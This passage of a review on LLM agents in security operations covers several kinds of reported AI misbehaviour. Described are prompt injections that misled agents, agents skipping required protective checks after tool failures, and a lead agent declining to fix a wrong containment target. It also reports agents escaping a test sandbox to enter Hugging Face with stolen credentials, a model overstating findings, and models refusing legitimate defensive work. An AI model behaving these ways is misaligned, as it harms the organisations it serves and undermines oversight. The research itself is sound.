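Some of those "wrong" actions might be defensible, since a human responder could also isolate the attacker's likely next machine as a precaution. Barnes has no human baseline, so the results don't show whether experienced analysts would score much better against the same answer key.

The scoring system also gives no penalty for failing to contain the attack. A correct containment earns one point and a wrong one loses half a point, up to a maximum loss of one point for each type of action. After two wrong isolations, further ones lose only the 0.1 points deducted at every step. These rules don't change the rates in the table, but they make the total score a poor guide to deployment. Barnes trained a small model on the scoring system, and it contained something in 75% of episodes and contained a wrong target in 70%.

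The published rates have changed since the preprint of 3 February 2026, which gave 72% for Sonnet 4.5 and 90% to 97% for the other three original models. The later rates are about 15 to 40 points lower. Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate and GPT-5.2 the highest or joint highest in both sets of figures, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

It is also unclear how many different incidents the models were tested on. The preprint describes 40 test incidents of standard difficulty, while the post describes 20 at each of three difficulty levels but still reports 40 standard episodes per model. If there were only 20 standard incidents, each model was presumably tested on each one twice, which gives less information than 40 different incidents. Even with 40 independent incidents, a measured rate of 45% would be compatible with a true rate from about 31% to 60%.

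The test settings may have lowered some models' scores. In *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), Barnes limited each response to 600 tokens and left reasoning at its default setting, so Kimi K2.5 reasoned before answering but Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 did not. The developers of all eight models tested also now have better ones.

OpenSec also runs no real attacks. *SecRespond* (2026) is closer to practice in that respect because it uses snapshots of ten cloud machines that testers compromised. Its 280 checkpoints cover both the investigation and the repair.

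### Planted instructions and false trails

Every OpenSec incident includes prompt injections, in one of three styles. Blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions affected at most 7.5% of a model's episodes. Text that imitated ordinary SOC material, such as a fake security advisory, worked best, affecting between 15% and 45%. More elaborate attempts, including some in several languages, affected no more than 15%.

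The two newest models did worst on the imitation material. It misled Opus 4.6 in 45% of episodes and Sonnet 4.6 in 42.5%, compared with 20% for the older Sonnet 4.5. An attacker who can plant such text might get the defender to take down its own servers.

However, the definition of a violation covers any tool call that contains something found only in the planted text, such as a domain name. As written, it would count both a decision to block that domain and a log search for it, which is a sensible way to investigate. The rates are therefore an upper limit on how often the planted text caused harm.

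False evidence can waste an agent's resources without producing a wrong verdict. *AgentLSD* (2026) planted decoys in web-hacking exercises where a program checked each solution. The checker rejected fake solutions but couldn't stop agents from spending their limited budget on the decoys. The paper warns against applying its measured effects directly to production systems, but it points to a similar risk in security logs, where a forged event marked "resolved" could make an agent close a case too early. Even a false trail that the agent eventually abandons gives an intruder more time.

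### Automatic containment compared with human review

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) measures what an organisation gains and loses by letting a model act. It fed a triage model's verdicts on 73 attack cases from a two-day run into a response simulator. Under one policy, a person reviewed every alert. Under another, software isolated the machine or account if the model answered "malicious" with confidence of at least 0.8, closed the alert if the model answered "benign", and sent everything else to a person.

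| | Person reviews every alert | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attack cases contained (of 73) | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews a day | 76 | 6 |

Automatic containment was three times as fast and needed far fewer reviews, but it contained about half as many attacks, partly because the model had closed some real ones. It also took 16 actions a day, two of them against harmless targets. It once isolated an engineer who was working on an incident.

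Raising the required confidence to 0.95 reduced the number of actions to 14 a day, of which 1.3 were wrong. About a third of the actions this removed were wrong, compared with an eighth of all actions at the lower threshold, so the model's confidence helped somewhat in finding its mistakes. Most of the mistakes still met the higher threshold. The study concludes that automation suits a narrow set of high-confidence actions that would do little damage if they were wrong.

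An agent that notices a mistake doesn't always correct it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes an exercise in which a lead agent isolated the wrong VPN gateway. An analyst agent found process records that placed the attack on a different gateway and objected, but the lead agent replied that it had no authority to change the target. The analyst agent then named the right gateway in its written account but left the wrong one in the field for the contained machine. Software that reads only that field would have treated the compromised gateway as still uncontained and the healthy one as correctly isolated. This was a single exercise, so it doesn't show how often such errors go uncorrected.

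### When a protective check is unavailable

Organisations often require a check before a risky action. An agent might have to confirm that daryl's server isn't running a critical service before isolating it. If the inventory that holds this information is offline, the agent can wait, find another reliable way to check, or isolate the server without checking.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in *The Detour Is the Danger* by deliberately making a tool fail during a test, a method called fault injection. They gave agents 12 office workflows in which a protective step had to come first. The agent had to save a copy of a file before changing it, scan a document and confirm permission before uploading it, and confirm which records it was allowed to see before running a database query.

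An attacker could cause such a failure without sending the agent any instructions. If several applications share a scanning service that limits requests, an attacker who controls one of them could use up the limit. The scanner would then reject the agent's request while the upload service kept working.

Ma and colleagues judged each run by what happened to the files, uploads and queries. The agent didn't have to use the original tool if it achieved the same protection another way. For example, copying a file with a different program before editing it counted as safe, but copying it afterwards didn't, because the original contents were already gone. They separately recorded whether the agent finished the task.

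The first experiment covered seven models and 756 runs. Even when every tool worked, agents lost the required protection in 84 of 251 completed runs (33.5%). When a fault targeted the protective service, the figure rose to 49.4%. That figure includes 41 of 249 runs (16.5%) in which the agent dropped the protection after encountering the failure, which Ma and colleagues call a downgrade.

A low number of downgrades isn't necessarily a good sign. GPT-4.1 mini had none, but it skipped the protection from the start in 25 of its 36 runs with targeted faults. DeepSeek Flash is the only model Ma and colleagues single out for keeping the protection in all 36 runs.

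### Why clearer failure messages didn't reliably help

A second experiment varied what the agent learned about the failure. Four models each attempted the same 12 workflows three times under each of nine conditions, for a total of 1,296 runs. The protective tool reported that it had failed, that its work was incomplete, or that its status was unknown. If agents went ahead because they misunderstood the situation, the explicit failure message should have led to the fewest downgrades.

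The type of result made very little difference. Agents dropped the protection in 43 of 143 runs (30%) after an explicit failure, 44 of 143 (31%) after an incomplete result and 48 of 142 (34%) after an unknown one. Chance could explain differences this small.

Ma and colleagues also gave agents cryptographically signed evidence of whether the protection was in place. For DeepSeek Flash, this reduced downgrades after an unknown status from 6 in 36 runs to none. For GPT-4o mini, it made no clear difference, with downgrades in 12 of 36 runs before and 13 of 34 after. In 68 runs across the experiment, agents continued with an unprotected action even though the verification tool had correctly reported that the protection was missing.

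Better messages weren't enough because the agents had the relevant information and still planned to bypass the check. Every downgrade came in a new model response after the agent had received the failure message, not from an action it had already scheduled. Sethi and colleagues had found that an explicit error stopped a model from inventing a tool's result, but an agent can accurately report that a check failed and then proceed without it.

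Repeated failures affected the models differently. DeepSeek V4 Pro downgraded in seven of 36 runs when the service could fail once, 16 when it could fail twice and 20 when it could fail three times. Qwen Plus downgraded in 13, 10 and 11 runs respectively, and in the last condition all 11 downgrades came right after the first failure. DeepSeek apparently kept trying the check for a while before downgrading.

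A test that measured only task completion would have missed nearly all of this, because the agents completed the task in 284 of the 314 runs with a downgrade.

### Putting the requirement outside the model

Because telling the agent about the failure was unreliable, Ma and colleagues built a gate in ordinary software that blocks any action whose protection is missing. Their third experiment compared no gate, a gate that only blocked, and a gate that also returned instructions for meeting the requirement. Of the 864 runs, 97 lost protection, all of them without a gate.

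A gate that covers every route to an action should produce that result, so the result is weak evidence about whether engineers could cover every route in a larger system. The gate's effect on useful work is more informative. When the service failed, GPT-4o mini safely finished nine of 35 tasks with the blocking gate, but 21 of 33 when the gate also gave guidance. DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. For a security agent, such guidance might name a second inventory to consult or the person who can approve an exception.

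Permission can also expire between the plan and the action. In scripted tests, the original gate accepted all 112 actions that relied on outdated permission, and a check added at execution rejected them all. An agent that gets approval to isolate a server and acts an hour later would need the same second check.

Most of the models were small or old, and the tasks were office work, so the rates don't predict how often a current security agent would skip a check. But the weakness doesn't depend on security knowledge, and an attacker can trigger it just by making a service unavailable.

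### Longer tasks and larger sets of tools

OpenSec allows only 15 steps, while a real investigation can take many more. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how performance changes as tasks get longer, using 580 scenarios from fields such as customer service, email and finance. It counted a new turn whenever the agent needed the result of one tool call to make the next.

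Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.3 out of 100 on tasks with one turn but 51.2 on tasks with seven. Scores also fell as more tools became available, from 78.2 with one to 62.3 with seven. Most scenarios needed only one to three turns, so the figures for the longest tasks come from relatively few cases.

If the agent had an independent 82.3% chance of getting each turn right, it would complete about 26% of seven-turn tasks. It actually completed 51.2%, perhaps because some mistakes are recoverable or because each step in a long task is easier. That result is equivalent to getting each turn right about 91% of the time. At that rate, an investigation with 20 dependent searches would succeed about 15% of the time, although nobody has shown that the trend continues that far.

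The models also made different types of mistakes. Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro most often left out a necessary tool call, which accounted for 46% to 57% of their failures. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Max more often repeated a call or chose the wrong tool. Naik and colleagues present this as a difference between stronger and weaker models, but GPT-OSS-120B, one of the weaker ones, also mostly failed by leaving calls out. In a SOC, an agent that omits a call could close daryl's alert without checking for a successful login.

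Having a second model review each proposed tool call helped more than adding safety advice to the prompt. The advice changed the scores of the three leading models by less than half a point, while the review raised the scores of all six models by 2.8 to 7.7 points. With the review, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 30 of the 151 scenarios it had previously failed and failed two of the 429 in which it had succeeded.

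However, the benchmark relies heavily on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which helped write the scenarios, graded the answers and served as the reviewer. Its grades matched human judgement in 56 of 60 sampled cases, but a reviewer and a grader based on the same model may miss the same errors. Naik and most of the other researchers work for Vectara, which sells one of the three agent platforms in the test.

Long runs can go wrong even after the agent has found the answer. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked agents to calculate an average from a file. In one run the agent got the right result early, then reread the file and repeated the calculation until it reached the ten-turn limit. The study used four tasks and older models such as GPT-4o, so it is weak evidence about current agents. Ordinary code can catch this repetition by counting identical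 calls.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Each of these tests examines one kind of failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) offers a common way to describe them, adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It measures reliability with 12 metrics in four dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used |
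| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence reveal when it is likely to fail? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How often does it break a rule, and how much harm follows? | Compliance, harm severity |

Outcome consistency is the simplest to calculate. The tester runs each task several times and finds p, the share of runs that succeed. The score for that task is:

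outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

If an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs, its success rate p is 0.8 and its score is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. The score is 1 if every run has the same outcome and 0 if half the runs succeed. A test's overall score is the average over its tasks.

The figure of 0.36 is low for an agent that is usually right because it reflects how often two runs disagree. If an organisation ran an agent with an 80% success rate twice on the same alert, and the runs were independent, both would succeed 64% of the time and both would fail 4% of the time. The results would conflict in the remaining 32% of cases.

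The formula scores consistent failure as highly as consistent success. In Eilertsen and colleagues' test on quiet logs, Claude 3 Haiku correctly answered "benign" in 89 of 100 runs, for a consistency of about 0.61. GPT-5-mini never gave that answer, so it scores a perfect 1. An agent that misses the same attack every time would also score 1, and an attacker could rely on that failure. A consistency score therefore means little unless the tester also reports accuracy.

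The number of repetitions also affects the consistency score. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. With so few runs, an agent that succeeds half the time at random will often have uneven results by chance, so its average consistency score will be about 0.2 instead of 0.

To measure robustness, the tester divides the agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its normal accuracy and caps the result at 1. An agent that normally solves 80% of tasks but only 60% when tools fail scores 0.75.

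Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent that reports 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the wrong answers. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the share of success-failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. A SOC that sends low-confidence cases to a person depends more on discrimination than on calibration. The Brier score, which uses the squared gap between confidence and outcome, reflects both.

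The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of breaking a rule and the average severity of a violation. An agent that breaks a rule in 5% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, still scores 0.975. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare but severe harm.

### What greater capability has improved

Rabanser and colleagues applied these metrics to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 research and file-handling tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. None of the tasks were security tasks, and nobody was trying to deceive the agents.

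Accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The averages hide some progress, as newer models state their confidence more accurately and break fewer rules. Incorrect charges and refunds are still the most common violation. Most models, old and new, handled failed tools and changed formats well.

Consistency improved little in newer models, which still solved a task on one run and failed it on another, even when testers minimized the randomness in their word choice. They tended to take similar actions each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a more capable model has more ways to approach a problem. Rewording the instructions still affected results, though somewhat less for the latest models.

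Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. This is a concern for any SOC that expects a better model to escalate the right cases, because the model's average confidence may be more accurate without its errors being any easier to identify.

The good results with failed tools seem to conflict with Ma and colleagues' findings because the two studies measured different things. Rabanser and colleagues' fault metric counts the tasks an agent still completes, and in Ma and colleagues' experiments, most agents that dropped a protection still completed the task. A high score for handling faults can therefore include tasks the agent completed by dropping a protection. A security team would need to count tasks completed with protections in place separately.

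The security evidence on newer models is thinner and less encouraging. In OpenSec, 72.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's containment actions followed trusted evidence, up from 39.2% for Sonnet 4.5. The newer model also no longer let incidents run without any response. But it acted against a wrong target in more than twice as many episodes and was more susceptible to planted text that resembled ordinary SOC material. In Ma and colleagues' first experiment, targeted faults raised the rate of lost protection by 22 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, while DeepSeek Flash kept every protection in place.

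## Case reports: refusals, silent failures and actions outside the task

Case reports describe failures that happened in real work. Some of these were in parts of the system that nobody had thought to test, so testing would have missed them.

### Hugging Face's investigation

Hugging Face used language models to detect and investigate the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes LLM-based triage that separates real signals from the daily noise in its security data. The company says that correlating those signals revealed the intrusion.

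The company's later technical timeline is less flattering. Several security tools, including the SIEM, raised signals during the attack, but nobody connected them or raised their priority in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Both accounts can be true if the triage system connected the signals late. The attackers took about two-thirds of their recorded actions on a Saturday and Sunday. They gained administrator rights over several internal groups of servers late on the Saturday and took their last recorded action almost 40 hours later. Hugging Face now pages a responder within minutes of a serious signal on any day of the week. This change suggests that one weakness was in getting warnings to a person, which a better model wouldn't fix.

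The team then used LLM agents to analyze the log of the attackers' actions, which held more than 17,000 events. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days. The attackers had compressed and encrypted much of their traffic, so a simple scan of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the team recovered after reproducing the key. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a later summary in which the company put the total at about 17,600 actions.

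The team had first tried this analysis with leading models, using their providers' commercial services. That attempt failed because the work required submitting real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face didn't name the models at first. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the later timeline identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused a large part of the work.

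The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. An open-weight model's parameters are public, so anyone with enough computing power can run it on their own machines. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI supports this part of the account, writing that Hugging Face was already using open models for containment and reconstruction when the two teams made contact.

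Hugging Face didn't know which model was behind the attack when it complained that its attacker was not bound by any usage policy. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* explains that OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals to test their hacking ability. The attacking agents therefore had fewer restrictions than the models the defenders first tried.

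Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that defenders can't rely on tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an attack (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). His business depends on open models, so he has an interest in this conclusion. But in its own disclosure, the company says the episode isn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

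A second team had a similar experience, though not in an emergency. Andrew Ng (2026), in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, describes asking Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for security flaws in OpenWorker, his team's own open-source agent. One stopped early, and the other was going to hand the work to a less capable model. OpenAI's coding tool mapped out possible lines of attack before refusing to go further. The team finished the review with two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Ng ran them in OpenWorker, which his letter also promotes.

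In both cases, people saw the refusal and chose another model. An agent working alone would need code that recognises a refusal, including one halfway through a task, and then either tries another model or hands the case to a person.

### Refusals in a defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse requests from defenders. The study used 2,390 exchanges from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, all from 2024. A program searched each response for phrases such as "I'm unable to". The search was meant to catch outright refusals, deflections and vague answers, all of which the study counts as refusals.

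By this measure, the models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The type of request mattered even more:

| Request | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing off routes an attacker could use) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| Contains a term such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
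| Contains no such term | 11.2% |
| Signals authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team" | 21.8% |
| Gives no such signal | 11.6% |

The way requests were sorted may explain why the zero for log analysis seems to conflict with Hugging Face's experience. The program put each request in the first category it matched, and log analysis came last, so a request to find malware in a log would count as malware analysis. Hugging Face's logs were also full of working attack code, while many students' logs may have contained nothing alarming.

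The program that detected refusals made many mistakes. In a sample of 200 responses, it flagged 100 as refusals, while human judges counted 70. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper limits, but this doesn't follow for all of them. The program flagged half of the sample but only an eighth of all responses, so the sample was far from typical. The published agreement figures imply that about 65 of the 100 flagged responses were real refusals, as were about five of the 100 unflagged ones. If the same proportions held across all responses, the overall rate would stay near 12%. The rates for system hardening and malware analysis would fall to about 31% and 26%, both still high.

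The finding on authorisation is the most surprising, because a defender would expect a justification to help. Campbell and colleagues suggest that justifying a request may mark it as sensitive. Models may also have learned that people attempting a jailbreak often claim to be security researchers.

Campbell and colleagues rewrote refused requests without the claim of authorisation to test whether it affected refusals. The refusal rate for the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of this drop could come from asking again, since a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. They don't report resubmitting the requests unchanged, which would have separated the two effects. They also found a 50% refusal rate when a request combined attack vocabulary with a claim of authorisation, but their other percentages imply that only about ten requests combined the two.

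The models seem to react to more than individual words. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which requests a model would refuse. A classifier given only the attack vocabulary and authorisation claims scored 0.572, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. One given a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. Removing a few alarming words from an agent's prompts may therefore not be enough to prevent refusals.

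Some refusals are hard to call mistakes. In one published example, a model refused a student who asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. The student had a legitimate reason, but an attacker could use the same program, and the model couldn't check who was asking.

Campbell and colleagues tested single exchanges, not agents. They argue that agents would do worse because a person can rephrase a request, while an agent may fail silently and report the task as complete. A security agent's setup instructions also often state that it is authorised to analyse threats, which could make refusals more likely. Both points are plausible but untested. The rates are for models that are now two years old, and the experiences of Hugging Face and Ng show only that the problem still existed in the summer of 2026.

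### Verified access for defenders

Providers restrict security work because attackers want the same help. In the application form for its access programme, OpenAI warns that malicious users may use these tools for larger and more sophisticated attacks. It also acknowledges that its automatic monitors may affect legitimate security work while it adjusts them. Since anyone can claim authorisation in a prompt, OpenAI and Anthropic now verify the customer instead and reduce refusals on approved accounts.

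Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Any customer can use the company's generally available models to triage alerts, but safeguards may interrupt malware analysis or exploit testing. Security teams that need to do such work can apply to the program, and Anthropic aims to respond within seven business days. It normally requires customers to let it retain their data to look for misuse, although organisations with an existing exemption can avoid this for now.

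OpenAI's Daybreak programme has had two tiers since August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red adds authorised attack testing and requires stronger checks. OpenAI reduces refusals for Blue customers on models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol. Its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, generally keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation also has Red approval. A defender without that approval may therefore have to choose between OpenAI's most capable model and one that refuses less.

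These programmes help only if a team joins before it needs them. Seven business days is longer than the campaign against Hugging Face, which lasted four and a half days. The Record reports that OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme only after the incident. Retaining data also removes one of the advantages Hugging Face found in running a model itself. Neither company states a refusal rate for approved customers in its terms.

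The terms matter more to organisations that buy their security from another company. Anthropic requires separate approval before a provider's staff can use this access to work on a customer's systems, and it isn't yet accepting applications for products that customers operate themselves. A vendor can build a triage agent on a generally available model instead, but the agent may trigger the safeguards when an alert involves malware.

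### Losing the model altogether

A refusal stops one request, but an organisation can also lose access to a model completely. In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that a jailbreak could get around Fable's safeguards on hacking. The block, which Forlini mentions in her report on Hugging Face, was evidently temporary, because Hugging Face was trying to use Fable in July.

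The cause would have made little difference to a security team that used Fable as its decision core. The team could have lost access without doing anything wrong, and neither a better prompt nor verified access would have restored the model. An open-weight model on the team's own machines can't become unavailable in this way, although the machines can fail.

Access can also end for a single customer. OpenAI may suspend trusted access at its sole discretion and without a refund, and Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access it has granted. A mistake at OpenAI once disrupted some users' access to Daybreak Blue. The company apologised and told those it had emailed to apply again under its current requirements, but did not guarantee that they would regain access.

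Routine security rules can also interrupt an unattended agent. Until 15 December 2026, customers on Anthropic's Defense Access tier may still connect their software with API keys, the passwords that programs use, but each key expires after seven days. An agent whose operators forget to renew its key will stop working within a week, though the failure should at least produce an error message.

### An empty verdict that looked like good news

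*The Day My AI SOC Went Quiet*, an unaudited report by one practitioner, Vobbili, describes a silent failure in a triage system he built and runs. One language model performs all the analyst roles. For each alert, the system normally posts a card in a team chat room with a verdict, the reasoning and a recommended action. A person must approve anything destructive. One afternoon, the cards stopped for most of an hour.

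The main model ran on a Mac that had crashed. Vobbili had prepared for this with software that sends each request to a backup model on a second computer if the first doesn't respond. The switch worked, but the backup was bad at filling in the structured form that the rest of the system expected. The failure went through four steps:

1. The main computer refused the connection, so the software passed the alert to the backup.
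2. The backup replied with the standard web code for success, and the software recorded a working connection.
3. The reply had the right format but contained no verdict and no reasoning.
4. The code that created the cards posted one only if it found a verdict. It found none and moved on to the next alert.

No step checked whether the model had assessed the alert, so none raised an error. The failover software only looked for a broken connection, and the card code treated a missing verdict as "nothing to report". Dashboards showed a healthy service throughout. A colleague eventually asked whether the system was having a slow day, and Vobbili spent about twenty minutes examining the chat software before he checked the model.

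A crash would have been safer, because without a backup the failed connection would have produced an error that Vobbili could have set to trigger an alarm. The mistake resembles one in Tsegai and colleagues' experiment, where agents treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. Here, however, the mistake occurred in ordinary code after the model had failed to answer, so a better main model wouldn't have prevented it.

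Vobbili's main fix was a short check that raises an error if the verdict or the reasoning is missing, so that the system can retry or escalate the alert. He also suggests having the failover software treat an empty answer as a failure, and he now sends a test alert through the system on a schedule to confirm that a card appears. These fixes catch missing answers but not wrong ones, so a backup that marked every alert "benign" and added a sentence of reasoning would pass all of them.

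The code Vobbili prints doesn't quite fit his account. Its form requires a verdict, and the library he appears to use normally raises an error when a required field is missing, so the system he was running probably had looser rules than the printed version. He doesn't say how many alerts went unreported or whether any were attacks, and the post advertises his failover software. Still, the error is simple enough that another team could look for it in its own system.

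### Agents that leave their assigned task

The attack on Hugging Face also shows agents going beyond their assignment. OpenAI had asked its models to solve exercises in exploiting software flaws, in an environment that was supposed to cut them off from the internet. The models escaped and, without being told to, entered Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for material related to the test.

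The agents don't seem to have been trying to cause damage. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's investigation, told Forlini that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to the cloud service, they used a setting that only simulates the result. They did use stolen credentials, however, which shows that an agent can avoid one obvious kind of harm and still go beyond the limits of its task.

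The UK AI Security Institute recorded agents exceeding their assigned scope in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%) in 2026. Safeguards were off in those runs (OpenAI had also reduced them in its own test), so that rate doesn't carry over to commercial agents with safeguards on.

A defensive agent may need less ingenuity to exceed its task because it starts with access to sensitive systems. If it finds a working administrator password while investigating daryl's alert, it might use the password to check another server that nobody asked it to enter. Tight permissions protect an organisation only if it has set them correctly. At Hugging Face, an old configuration error let the attackers control several groups of servers with one stolen credential.

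An agent can also stay within its task and misreport the outcome. In November 2025, Anthropic described a spying campaign in which attackers had used Claude to carry out most of the work. Claude often overstated its findings. It sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its claims, which slowed them down. If a defender's agent falsely reported that it had reset a stolen password, the defender might close the case while the attacker still had access. Software can prevent that particular mistake by checking in the login system whether the password has changed.

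### From single cases to rates

One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure is possible. A team that planned to use a hosted model in an emergency can no longer assume that the model will accept real attack code. If a case report explains the mechanism, as Vobbili's does, other teams can check whether they have the same weakness.

Case reports can't show how often a failure happens without a count of the times nothing went wrong. Hugging Face reported one blocked investigation, but nobody has published how many investigations hosted models completed without trouble. Public cases are also a skewed sample, because a refusal annoys someone who can write about it, while a wrongly closed alert may go unnoticed.

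The people who publish these accounts also often have something to gain. SANS Internet Storm Center warns that OpenAI's disclosure also advertises its models' abilities, and Delangue and Ng both promote open models. Early versions can be wrong as well. Hugging Face revised its timeline to clarify that the attackers had used a customer's unsecured software at the cloud company Modal and hadn't broken into Modal itself. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the same revision softened a claim that the agents had reached the test's answers. Neither correction changes the account of the blocked requests, which became more specific when Hugging Face named the models.

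## Field studies and surveys of security teams

Researchers have studied how security teams use language models day to day by interviewing practitioners, reading their online discussions and working beside them as junior analysts. Their studies from 2026 show fairly clearly which tasks teams give the models. They contain very little on how many attacks the models miss, because a security operations center rarely finds out about missed attacks.

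### What practitioners hand over

Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 892 Reddit posts about LLMs in security operations for *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, a paper presented at SOUPS, a conference on usable privacy and security. The posts date from December 2022 to September 2025, and all but 29 come from the forum r/cybersecurity. Nobody could verify the posters' jobs, and Reddit users probably follow new technology more closely than most practitioners do. The figures count posts rather than people or organisations, so they don't measure adoption rates.

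Triage and incident response came up most often, in 139 of the 325 posts about particular uses. But among posts that described uses people had already adopted, only 18% concerned triage or incident response, while 28% concerned scripts and search queries and 26% concerned reports and documentation. Nath and colleagues call much of this use "independent", meaning that analysts pick up a tool such as ChatGPT on their own initiative. Scripts, queries and reports are fairly easy to check, since an analyst can try a script on test data or compare a draft report with their notes. Checking a verdict on an alert may mean repeating the investigation.

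In triage and response, posters mostly described the model as an adviser. Some let it assess alerts first, then approved or rejected its proposals. One team let it resolve noisy, low-impact alerts and reviewed only the outliers. Only five posts described systems that handled entire types of task with minimal human involvement. In one, a self-described chief information security officer (CISO) reported that an LLM-powered system judges how serious an incident is, then isolates machines or disables accounts by itself.

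Use appears to be growing. From November 2023 to September 2024, 7 of 26 posts on adoption (27%) described active use, compared with 181 of 312 (58%) over the next 11 months.

### Reliability and the cost of checking

Practitioners liked what the tools could do and how fast they were, but few trusted them:

| Topic | Positive posts | Negative posts |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 174 | 97 |
| Efficiency | 54 | 10 |
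| Reliability | 3 | 55 |
| Security and privacy | 6 | 46 |
| Autonomy | 6 | 41 |
| Cost | 5 | 30 |

Many of the complaints about reliability came from experience. One poster made up a name for a piece of malware, and the model described it as if it existed.

Analysts have to check unreliable output, which takes time. One analyst reported that an LLM had cut triage from about 45 minutes to less than two. Another, whose team had replaced its SOAR platform with an LLM workflow, reported spending nearly four times as much effort correcting the model as dealing with incidents. Both accounts could be accurate, because the time saved depends on how much the analyst rechecks. *SherAgent* found that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes to investigate a high-severity alert. An agent that does this in two minutes saves most of that time if the analyst accepts its verdict without checking it, but none if the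 analyst repeats the work.

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) found the same reluctance in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, for which they interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Most interviewees valued LLMs for reports and summaries but rejected them for core decisions such as detecting and analysing incidents. They often blamed errors on missing context. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft because it lacked the context that large encrypted transfers at night were normal there. A CISO suggested comparing each new alert with past cases, but more than half of the alerts in the SOC described in *SherAgent* had no precedent.

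Of the five risks Thurner and colleagues asked about, interviewees rated over-reliance highest, mainly because an analyst who trusts the model too much may let an attack through. Prompt injection wasn't on the list, but many interviewees raised it themselves, so the ratings don't show whether it worries them more than over-reliance. A few admitted that they didn't always check the model's output. One manager described how skipping checks could become normal. The model works well for a while, someone skips a review because it is easier, and eventually the model is making decisions without anyone having agreed to it.

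Many interviewees still wanted to adopt LLMs, citing pressure from competitors and attackers. The CISO of a company with more than 150,000 employees already used one to triage "impossible traveller" alerts, which flag accounts that log in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. Nearly every interviewee mentioned retrieval, a safeguard that supplies the model with relevant documents, but only one reported using it.

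### Assistants built inside working SOCs

At a workshop in February 2026, two research teams reported on assistants they had built after working inside a SOC. In *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues describe how two graduate students joined a company's security team for six months, handled its alerts and built three tools with the analysts. One tool uses the team's written records of its methods to turn an analyst's question into a SIEM query. Another summarises an incident's alerts and logs and proposes a root cause.

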